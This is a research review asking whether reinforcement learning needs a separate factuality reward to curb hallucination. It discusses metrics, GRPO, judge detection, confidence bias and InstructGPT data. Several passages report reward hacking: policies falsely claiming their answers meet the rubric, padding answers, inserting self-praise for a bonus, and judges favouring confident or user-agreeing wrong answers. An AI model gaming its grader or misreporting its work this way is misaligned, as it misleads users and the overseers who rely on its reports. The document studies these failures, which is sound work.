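# Does reducing hallucination in language models need its own reward term in reinforcement learning?

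## What counts as a hallucination, and where does the reward act on it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training, or fine-tuning). Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely.

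Models that have gone through all of this still state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. One remedy is to add a separate reward term that scores truth. Others argue that this term is unnecessary because rewarding good answers in general already reduces fabrication.

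### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent but factually wrong content.

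The same sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts its source, so it fails the summarisation standard, but it is correct by the standard of general question answering. Liu and colleagues resolve such cases by specifying a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which determines how much of that world the model has access to; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and a response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

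A slightly wider definition fits the reinforcement learning experiments better, in which a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the available evidence. Its opposite is grounding, which *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines as support from the supplied document where there is one and from reliable world knowledge otherwise. The wider definition also covers confident claims that nobody can verify. Automatic checkers often treat those claims as failures, but the checker in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) withholds reward only when a retrieved document contradicts the response.

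*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead measures hallucination against the model's training data and input, and treats factuality as a different problem. Under this definition, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics in late 2024, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply from outside, since few people can search a model's training data. *HalluLens* builds its own tests from Wikipedia and assumes that most models have trained on it. The term "extrinsic hallucination" can also cause confusion, because the summarisation literature uses it for content that cannot be verified from the source, while *HalluLens* uses it for content inconsistent with the training data.

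Neither declining to answer (abstention) nor leaving something out of an answer (omission) counts as hallucination under any of these definitions. A model that always replied "I don't know" would therefore never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Bang and colleagues note that abstaining prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge.

### Why fluent text can be false

Fluent text is grammatical, well ordered and plausible in its context. Pretraining makes a model fluent by fitting it to the patterns of written language. According to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), this optimisation favours coherent and contextually appropriate text over accurate text. Pretraining does remove some errors, such as misspellings, because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents. A person's birthday follows no such pattern and may appear in the training data once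 or never, and a sentence with the wrong date is as fluent as one with the right date.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They take the pretrained model and use its probabilities to classify statements as valid or erroneous, on a test set of half valid statements and half random errors. If the model misclassifies a share $\mathrm{err}_{iiv}$ of them, then its rate of generating errors satisfies

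$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is tiny for birthdays (364 wrong dates for each right one), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. When nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, a classifier cannot tell them apart, and a generator must make errors at a comparable rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound applies to the model before post-training and leaves open what a reward can do afterwards. For example, the model could avoid these errors by abstaining.

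### Counting claims in one short biography

Take an invented engineer, Ilse Marden. A reference record holds five points: she was a hydrologist; she was born in Trieste in 1921; she designed the Corvo Dam; she received the Hallam Medal in 1964; she died in 1999. Asked who she was, a model writes:

> Ilse Marden was a hydrologist, born in Trieste in 1921. She designed the Corvo Dam, received the Hallam Medal in 1971 and died in Vienna in 1999.

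The usual procedure for long answers is to split the text into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and check each claim against evidence. This answer makes eight: occupation, birthplace, birth year, dam, medal, year of the medal, year of death, and place of death. Six are supported, and the year of the medal is false. The place of death is unsupported because the record doesn't give one, though she may well have died in Vienna.

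*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard notation. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $S$ of them have support, its factual precision is $P = S/T$ and its detail level is $S$. Many papers add recall at a fixed budget $K$, $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, and report F1@K, the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$. Coverage is how much of the information the question calls for appears in the answer. The answer above gets the medal's year wrong, so it supplies four of the five points.

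In another pair of answers, the short one reads "Ilse Marden was a hydrologist who designed the Corvo Dam." The padded one says that she was a hydrologist and then adds nine true statements about dams in general.

| Answer | Claims $T$ | Detail level $S$ | Precision $P$ | F1@8 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Padded | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

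Shortening the answer raises precision to its maximum but halves coverage. Padding it raises both precision and detail level and gives a perfect F1@8, but the padded answer tells the reader almost nothing about Ilse Marden. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of padding, in which a model asked who Leon Wildes is identified him as an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowers measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gives long answers.

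Measuring coverage needs a checklist for each question, so fewer papers report it. Wang and colleagues divide each checklist into required and optional points. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to how many required points it covers. If it covers all of them, optional points can add as much as 0.2 more.

Papers also compute "hallucination rate" differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues use the share of incorrect claims ($1-P$) for long answers and the share of wrong answers for short questions. Wang and colleagues score grounding for the whole response, so one unsupported sentence makes it fail. The full answer above has a hallucination rate of 25% under the claim-level measure but fails under the response-level one. An abstention makes no claims, so its precision is 0/0, which Amatya and colleagues set to zero by convention. Short-answer graders avoid this problem by adding a third category,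 "not attempted", but the reward designer still has to choose a value for it.

### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$. It is a distribution over possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for updating the policy. One round of GRPO works as follows.

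1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues sample eight.
2. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of responses with negative advantage, while a penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

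Over many rounds this pursues the objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average reward for the policy's responses to the training prompts and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty does not test truth. It protects the starting model's habits, its false claims included.

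For a group of $n$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, GRPO computes the advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)} .$$

Some variants, including the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use, leave out the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose the three Marden answers form one group, and a judge of general quality gives the full answer 8 out of 10, the short one 5 and the padded one 2. The advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Every word of the full answer gets the same +1.22, so the update reinforces "1971" and "Vienna" along with "Trieste". If precision were the reward instead, the full answer would get −1.41 and the other two +0.71 each. The update would then push the policy away from the most informative answer, and towards the padded one as strongly as towards the short one.

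The advantage is relative to the group, so a penalty that every response shares cancels out. If all the sampled biographies give the same wrong year and lose the same number of points for it, the advantages do not discourage that year. Factual accuracy affects training only when it varies between responses and the scores reflect that variation.

### Where the reward comes from

A preference reward model is a second network trained on pairs of responses, each marked with the one that people or another AI system preferred. It then gives any new response a single score. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Factual accuracy can affect which response is preferred, but only to the extent that the people or systems comparing the two notice it.

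An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read the response and rate it, for instance from 0 to 10, in place of a trained scorer. A rubric breaks the judgement into a checklist. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the fraction of criteria that the response passes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a weighted form, in which negative weights mark things a response should avoid. Often a language model also writes the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes 7 to 20 items per prompt from a reference answer and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

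A correctness check compares the response with a known right answer, by exact match in mathematics or by running tests on code. The check is precise, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that it depends entirely on having a verifiable answer. A biography has no such answer, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to extract the claims from each response and search the web for evidence on each one. This took about two minutes per response before they reduced it to under five seconds.

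### Three ways truth can enter, or fail to

A factuality signal is any training information computed from whether claims are true or supported. Deciding whether such a signal needs its own reward term requires distinguishing three arrangements.

In the first case, the reward scores general quality and includes no factuality signal. The scorer has neither evidence to check claims against nor instructions to check them.

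In the second, the factuality signal is built into another part of training. A judge may receive search results along with the response, or a rubric may include the item "the dates are correct". The signal can also be in the preference data, even when the training objective has no separate truth term. Amatya and colleagues describe one such method, FLAME (2024), which ranks responses to factual prompts by precision and trains on the resulting preference pairs. A correctness reward on short factual questions is also a factuality signal, though it is the whole score rather than an addition to one. In mathematics, the same kind of reward checks the final result and doesn't measure whether the model states facts about people or events correctly.

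The third arrangement is a dedicated factuality term, with its own weight $a$:

$$R = R_{quality} + a\cdot R_{fact} .$$

Rewards used in practice usually have more terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separately weighted terms for recall of known facts, precision and truthfulness, plus a general reward with weight 0.1. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead drop $R_{quality}$ and rely on the KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

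The claim that low hallucination emerges on its own is that hallucination falls under the first arrangement, where $a = 0$ and the general score contains no added truth check. Success with a search-equipped judge is therefore not evidence for it. Nor is a developer's statement that the reward had no factuality term, unless we also know how the developer built the preference data. Rubrics are hard to classify because items drawn from a reference answer reward particular true content but don't necessarily penalise false additions.

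A dedicated term's failure at one weight can mislead in the same way, because the term might work at another. If the judge's scores for the Marden answers are put on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) and $R_{fact}$ is precision, the full answer, with its two hallucinations, still earns the highest total for any weight $a$ below 1.2. Above 1.2 the short answer beats the full one, and above 2.4 the padded answer does too.

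### "The model improved" and "it fabricates less"

A general quality score combines completeness, tone, relevance, formatting and perhaps accuracy, so it can rise while any one of these gets worse. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a 0–10 quality rating from an LLM judge as the reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which another LLM judge compares responses, rose from 54.7 to 55.0, but the share of incorrect claims in its long answers also rose, from 61.9% to 65.4%. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%.

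These shifts are small, the model is small, and most of the scores come from automatic graders. Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on a single 8-billion-parameter model and found that the choices of evidence source, $K$ and LLM judge each changed the results more than any of the methods did. The result is therefore weak evidence that quality rewards increase fabrication, though it is decent evidence that a quality benchmark cannot replace a measurement of fabrication.

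A lower hallucination rate can be just as ambiguous, because a model can reach it by removing false claims or by making fewer claims of every kind. The number of correct claims and the total number of claims together show which happened. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same model on their contradiction check, its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If only 5 of the 13.6 claims had been correct, precision would still have risen, and the rate alone would not have shown the loss of correct claims.

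## Can a judge of general quality detect fabrication?

A wrong date or an invented place of death makes a biography less useful. A judge that recognised either error would lower the answer's score, even if its instructions mentioned only overall quality. This is the best reason to expect low hallucination without a factuality term. The judge can be a much larger model than the policy, so it may be accurate on facts that the policy gets wrong. It doesn't have to catch every error. If answers with false claims score even slightly lower on average, many rounds of updates will move the policy away from them.

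That argument works only if fabrication does not raise the score in some other way. But judges also reward completeness, and an invented detail makes an answer look more complete.

### When does a guess pay?

Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose the policy is writing about Ilse Marden and could add a place of death. The judge pays $g$ for the extra claim. If the claim is false, the judge detects this with probability $d$ and deducts $c$. If the claim is true with probability $p$, adding it changes the expected score by

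$$g - (1-p)\,d\,c ,$$

which is positive when

$$p > 1 - \frac{g}{d\,c} .$$

The right-hand side is the threshold a claim has to exceed. With $g = 1$ and $c = 4$, it depends on detection as follows.

| Detection $d$ | Expected deduction for a false claim, $d\cdot c$ | Claims worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | All of them |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Those with $p$ above 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Those with $p$ above about 0.72 |
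| 1.0 | 4.0 | Those with $p$ above 0.75 |

At $d = 0.2$, a false claim receives an average penalty of 0.8 and a reward of 1, so even a pure invention raises the score on average. Even perfect detection leaves some hallucination, because a claim that is wrong one time in five still raises the average score. The policy learns from the rewards, without calculating $p$, which kinds of claim tend to raise the score, so it can drop the risky ones only if it has some internal way of telling them from safer ones.

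A dedicated factuality term raises $d$, $c$ or both. Adding a separate checker that catches 90% of false claims and also deducts 4 for each raises the total expected deduction from 0.8 to 4.4, and the bar from zero to about 0.77. A developer could instead keep only the weak judge and raise its deduction to 18, which gives the same bar of 0.72 as $d = 0.9$ with a deduction of 4.

Those two fixes stop being equivalent once the judge makes mistakes about true claims. If it wrongly deducts $c$ from a true claim with probability $f$ (and $f$ is below $d$), the bar becomes

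$$p > \frac{d - g/c}{d - f} .$$

With $f = 0.05$, the threshold for including a claim is about 0.76 under the accurate judge and about 0.96 under the weak judge with the large deduction. A policy trained under the second setup would leave out many correct claims, so a heavy penalty is a poor substitute for good detection.

None of this requires the deduction to have its own weight. A general judge given search results before scoring could also reach $d = 0.9$, and the policy would then face the same incentives. A rubric with a factual item might have the same effect. So the case for a separate term depends on how often existing judges detect false claims and how much they deduct for them.

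### How often do judges notice?

The most encouraging figures come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated more than 100 reward models and LLM judges, partly on 475 factual prompts taken from real conversations. Each prompt comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, some written by models instructed to insert subtle errors. The leading scorers ranked the accurate answer first between 67% and 87% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most of these scorers are general-purpose, so judges of general quality can clearly detect some false content.

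These percentages are not values of $d$, because an answer with many errors gives a judge many chances to notice one. Suppose a judge notices each false claim 20% of the time, never flags a true one, and picks at random among the answers in which it noticed nothing. It would choose correctly about 31% of the time if each bad answer had one error, 61% with five errors and 85% with ten. So a judge could score high on the benchmark and still usually miss the single wrong year in Marden's biography.

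Some of the labels are also wrong. Two language models decided which answers were accurate, and the benchmark kept only cases where they agreed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspect items, and about half of those in the factuality set were mislabeled. In one, the user asked for a description of a frozen Venusian planet. The answer labeled as better said that Venus is hot, while one labeled as wrong described the hypothetical planet. Because the audit looked only at suspect items, it doesn't give an error rate for the whole set.

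The top-ranked model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the accurate answer 84.6% of the time. It is a general reward model with no separate truth score, but according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), several of the language models that labelled its preference pairs had web search. Some of its ability to detect errors may therefore come from a factuality signal in the labels, so it is a doubtful example of that ability emerging without one.

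Search can also help during judging. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that annotators may give too much weight to the writing when an answer is full of factual statements. It describes a judge with web search and code execution, which often, but not always, agreed better with the ground truth. A judge may still go wrong when given the right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers for question-answering tasks with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them. Real references are rarely wrong on purpose, but a judge with a mistaken belief could resist a correct reference in the same way.

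Judges react to some signs of bad sourcing. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) altered the reference list of one response in each pair and left the response's text unchanged. Future publication years, wrong past years and scrambled titles each lowered all four judges' preference for the altered response, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. A judge can notice a scrambled title without looking anything up, so these drops don't establish that the judges check citations.

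In the same experiments, three general language models used as judges favoured longer responses by 5.9 to 11.2 points, while a trained Skywork reward model did not. The reward for an extra claim, $g$, therefore differs between judges, and a scorer that does not reward length gives the policy less incentive to pad an answer with guesses.

### Confident answers score higher than hedged ones

A policy can also keep a low-confidence claim and mark it as uncertain. "She may have died in Vienna, but I'm not certain" doesn't present Vienna as a fact, so it is much less of a hallucination than the flat statement. A general reward will train this behavior only if it scores a hedged error above a confident one.

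Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tend to favor responses that express high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse responses from the original RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, for both the better and the worse responses.

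Models trained with such rewards became overconfident. Leng and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Standard PPO generally raised accuracy over the starting model but worsened calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy less closely.

They tried two repairs. One, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. On grade-school mathematics with Llama3-8B it cut calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It strips out the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of past scores:

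$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.9$, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. Neither method needs new labels of what is true. Both use preference as a stand-in for correctness, so a false answer that the reward model likes would still earn a bonus for confidence.

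Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five, four of them at or near the state of the art, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Some answers were hedged with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sound reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. All five significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

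Fein and colleagues could remove much of this without retraining. They fed each reward model the same answers in hedged and direct form and recorded its final-layer activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score. Subtracting the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction $\mathbf p$ that stands for hedging. They then took that direction out of the activations $\mathbf h$ for every new response:

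$$\mathbf h_{\mathrm{null}} = \mathbf h - \alpha(\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p ,$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for full removal.

The correction significantly reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, a reward model still preferred the direct version when it ranked the plain answers correctly, but preferred the hedged version when it ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A related correction for stated confidence (low, medium or high) had more mixed results. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one 8-billion-parameter model. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength, and only a half-strength version avoided the drop.

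The tests used questions with checkable answers, and Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected uncertainty scores. We don't yet know how much fabrication the correction would prevent.

Another of their experiments tested whether reward models still favour correct answers they can recognise when the user suggests a wrong one. They kept only questions on which a model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They could detect the error but gave more weight to agreement with the user. Removing a single direction did not fix this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

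### Reward models that hallucinate

The illustration used the same $d$ for all claims. But a judge will probably miss more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, and the policy is also most likely to be wrong about obscure people.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how a trained reward model fails in such cases. They argue that when a fine-tuned model gets a question beyond its knowledge, it makes a blind guess that resembles the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A reward model would therefore guess a score similar to those given to the unfamiliar examples it was trained on.

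To test this, they trained reward models to output 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, on multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions. Half of the familiar training examples were correct, while the unfamiliar ones were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the first version's outputs drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answers were right or wrong.

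Kang and colleagues expected overestimated rewards to do more harm than underestimated ones. Scoring an invented fact as true teaches the policy to invent more, whereas scoring a true but obscure fact as false only makes its answers somewhat less detailed. The researchers therefore designed a four-step method for building what they call a conservative reward model.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
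2. Have it write responses to a set of prompts.
3. Score those responses with FActScore, an automatic fact-checking pipeline, giving +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one.
4. Train the reward model on the scored responses, starting from the same pretrained model.

The writer and the reward model share the same pretraining, so the same facts are unfamiliar to both. Because the writer gets most of those facts wrong, the reward model learns to give low scores to unfamiliar claims.

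For comparison, a standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 gets many things right that the smaller Llama2 7B cannot verify, so this data gives high scores to unfamiliar claims. The standard reward model vastly overestimated the true reward on unfamiliar inputs, while the conservative one did not.

They then ran PPO with each reward model, keeping all other training details the same. The two policies produced about the same number of true facts in biographies and plot summaries, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model before reinforcement learning described a furry yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

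If the judge scored accurately, a reward of +2 for a correct claim and −3 for a false one would make a claim worth stating only when its probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds 0.6. If the judge scores claims too highly on the topics the policy knows least about, that threshold no longer applies there, and even unlikely claims become worth stating.

These experiments do not directly test general quality rewards, because their reward scored only factuality. They also used one small model and relied on FActScore both to label the training data and to measure the outcome. The same mechanism should still affect general reward models whenever their training data contains good answers that they cannot verify. The experiments also suggest that a dedicated factuality term can fail in the same way if a trained model computes it.

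### When the policy trains against the judge

A judge may also err more often during training than on ordinary responses, because reinforcement learning makes the responses it wrongly rewards more common. The clearest measurements of this come from rubrics.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on medical and science questions. One LLM judge applied a rubric to the model's responses during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubric to responses from successive checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the rubric items that the training judge had newly started to credit but all three panel members rejected.

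With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In about 18% of the wrongly credited items across all runs, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made. In another 21%, the judge accepted a response on the right general topic in place of the specific claim. Most of these errors involve missing rather than false content, but a judge that accepts a response for being on the right topic is unlikely to catch a wrong date.

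*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a similar way to monitor for reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A growing gap between their grades indicates reward hacking, whereas a constant gap could just mean that one judge is stricter. To counter reward hacking, the method leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

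Policies can also learn to make false claims about their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model increasingly claimed that its response satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give it a high score. The researchers flagged such responses and had Qwen3-32B regrade them, with instructions to give no credit for these claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content item. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An answer that falsely claims to contain a full derivation is a hallucination under the definition used here, and the general reward was reinforcing it.

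In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a related failure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge found explicit self-praise in the response. After the policy learned to earn the bonus, the total reward kept rising, but the underlying rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, the starting model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 without the bonus and lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. Because the researchers planted the bias, the result shows how a policy exploits such a weakness, not how often real judges have it.

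Sometimes the rubric itself rewards an unsupported claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the supplied evidence cannot support the conclusion the question demands. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for these tasks without any hint that an honest answer would have to admit the gap. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score well on each rubric. A separate judge scored this answer and an honest one, and a final check compared Claude's answer with a list of claims that the evidence permits or rules out. On 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them, gave an unsupported answer at least as high a score as the honest one.

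One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. One rubric item gave full marks for answering 0.0%, as though a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. A response of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gives no such number scored 36.

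In a harder set of 45 tasks, rubrics written from the list of permitted claims never failed in this way, while those written by the best of the eleven models failed on 36%. Giving the rubric writers explicit safety guidance did not eliminate the difference. The exact rates are less certain, since changing only the final check moved one model's failure rate from 33% to 76%. Qin and colleagues also used an attacker that could read the rubric rather than training a policy, which would have to find the weakness by trial and error.

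A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. Frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

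The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were correct or that unwanted content was absent. In the earlier illustration's terms, $g$ was large and $c$ was close to zero, so better detection could barely change the reward. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration was trained only once.

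The judges without a rubric also provide the best evidence in these studies for emergence. They rated the trained model's answers unfavourably overall and detected that its facts had become worse. However, their instructions listed factual correctness among five qualities to rate, and no policy had been trained to raise their scores. *RubricArmor* cites an earlier finding that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers quality as measured by a better reward model. But GPT-OSS-120B remained reliable when used for training in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, which gives some reason to expect that a frontier judge of overall quality would too.

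## Did preference-based training reduce fabrication without a factuality term?

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying developers. OpenAI trained it from GPT-3, an earlier pretrained model, in a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward came from a reward model trained on people's preferences, with no separate term for truth. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, but in OpenAI's own ratings the whole improvement came in the supervised stage, before the reinforcement learning.

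### InstructGPT against two baselines

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps.

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised model.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
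3. PPO trained the supervised model against this reward, with a KL penalty and some continued training on ordinary text.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" measured fabrication on closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Human raters marked whether each answer contained made-up information. GPT-3's answers did 41% of the time and InstructGPT's 21%.

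OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also says that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3. The accompanying table includes a column for the supervised model. Its figures combine models of three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
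| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The supervised model is the right baseline for judging the preference reward's effect, because reinforcement learning started from it. Imitation training cut the hallucination rate from 41.4% to 7.8%. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled it, to 17.2% according to the InstructGPT announcement or 21% according to the paper.

The second row, which favours the preference reward, gives scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Imitation slightly lowered the score, and reinforcement learning doubled it. Ouyang and colleagues note that their models gave more truthful answers without being instructed to, except for the smallest, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One plausible reason is that contractors recognise many popular misconceptions without looking anything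 up, so they would have ranked answers that repeated them lower.

The rise in closed-domain fabrication is harder to explain, because the contractors had the source text in front of them and could have caught the fabrications. The labelling instructions may be part of the reason. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking answers for training, but did the reverse in the final evaluation. An invented detail that made a summary look more useful may therefore have barely lowered its ranking in training, even if the contractor noticed the detail.

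Length may account for some of the rise too. The answers that contractors wrote to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or word fragments), and half of them had 18 or fewer. A model that imitates such answers will tend to write briefly and make few claims. Because the raters marked whole answers, fewer claims also mean fewer chances to fail. If each claim has an independent 4% chance of being unsupported, an answer with $n$ claims fails with probability

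$$1 - 0.96^{\,n},$$

which is 7.8% for two claims and 18.5% for five. So going from about two claims per answer to about five could produce the whole increase without any change in factual precision. This is only an illustration, since the published rates come without claim counts, but it means that the 7.8% and the 17.2% don't establish that reinforcement learning made individual claims less reliable.

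Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model in 73.4% of comparisons, even though InstructGPT fabricated more and the raters' instructions for most tasks now put truthfulness above helpfulness. The win rate covers all kinds of prompts and the hallucination rate covers only closed-domain ones, so a model can do better on the first and worse on the second.

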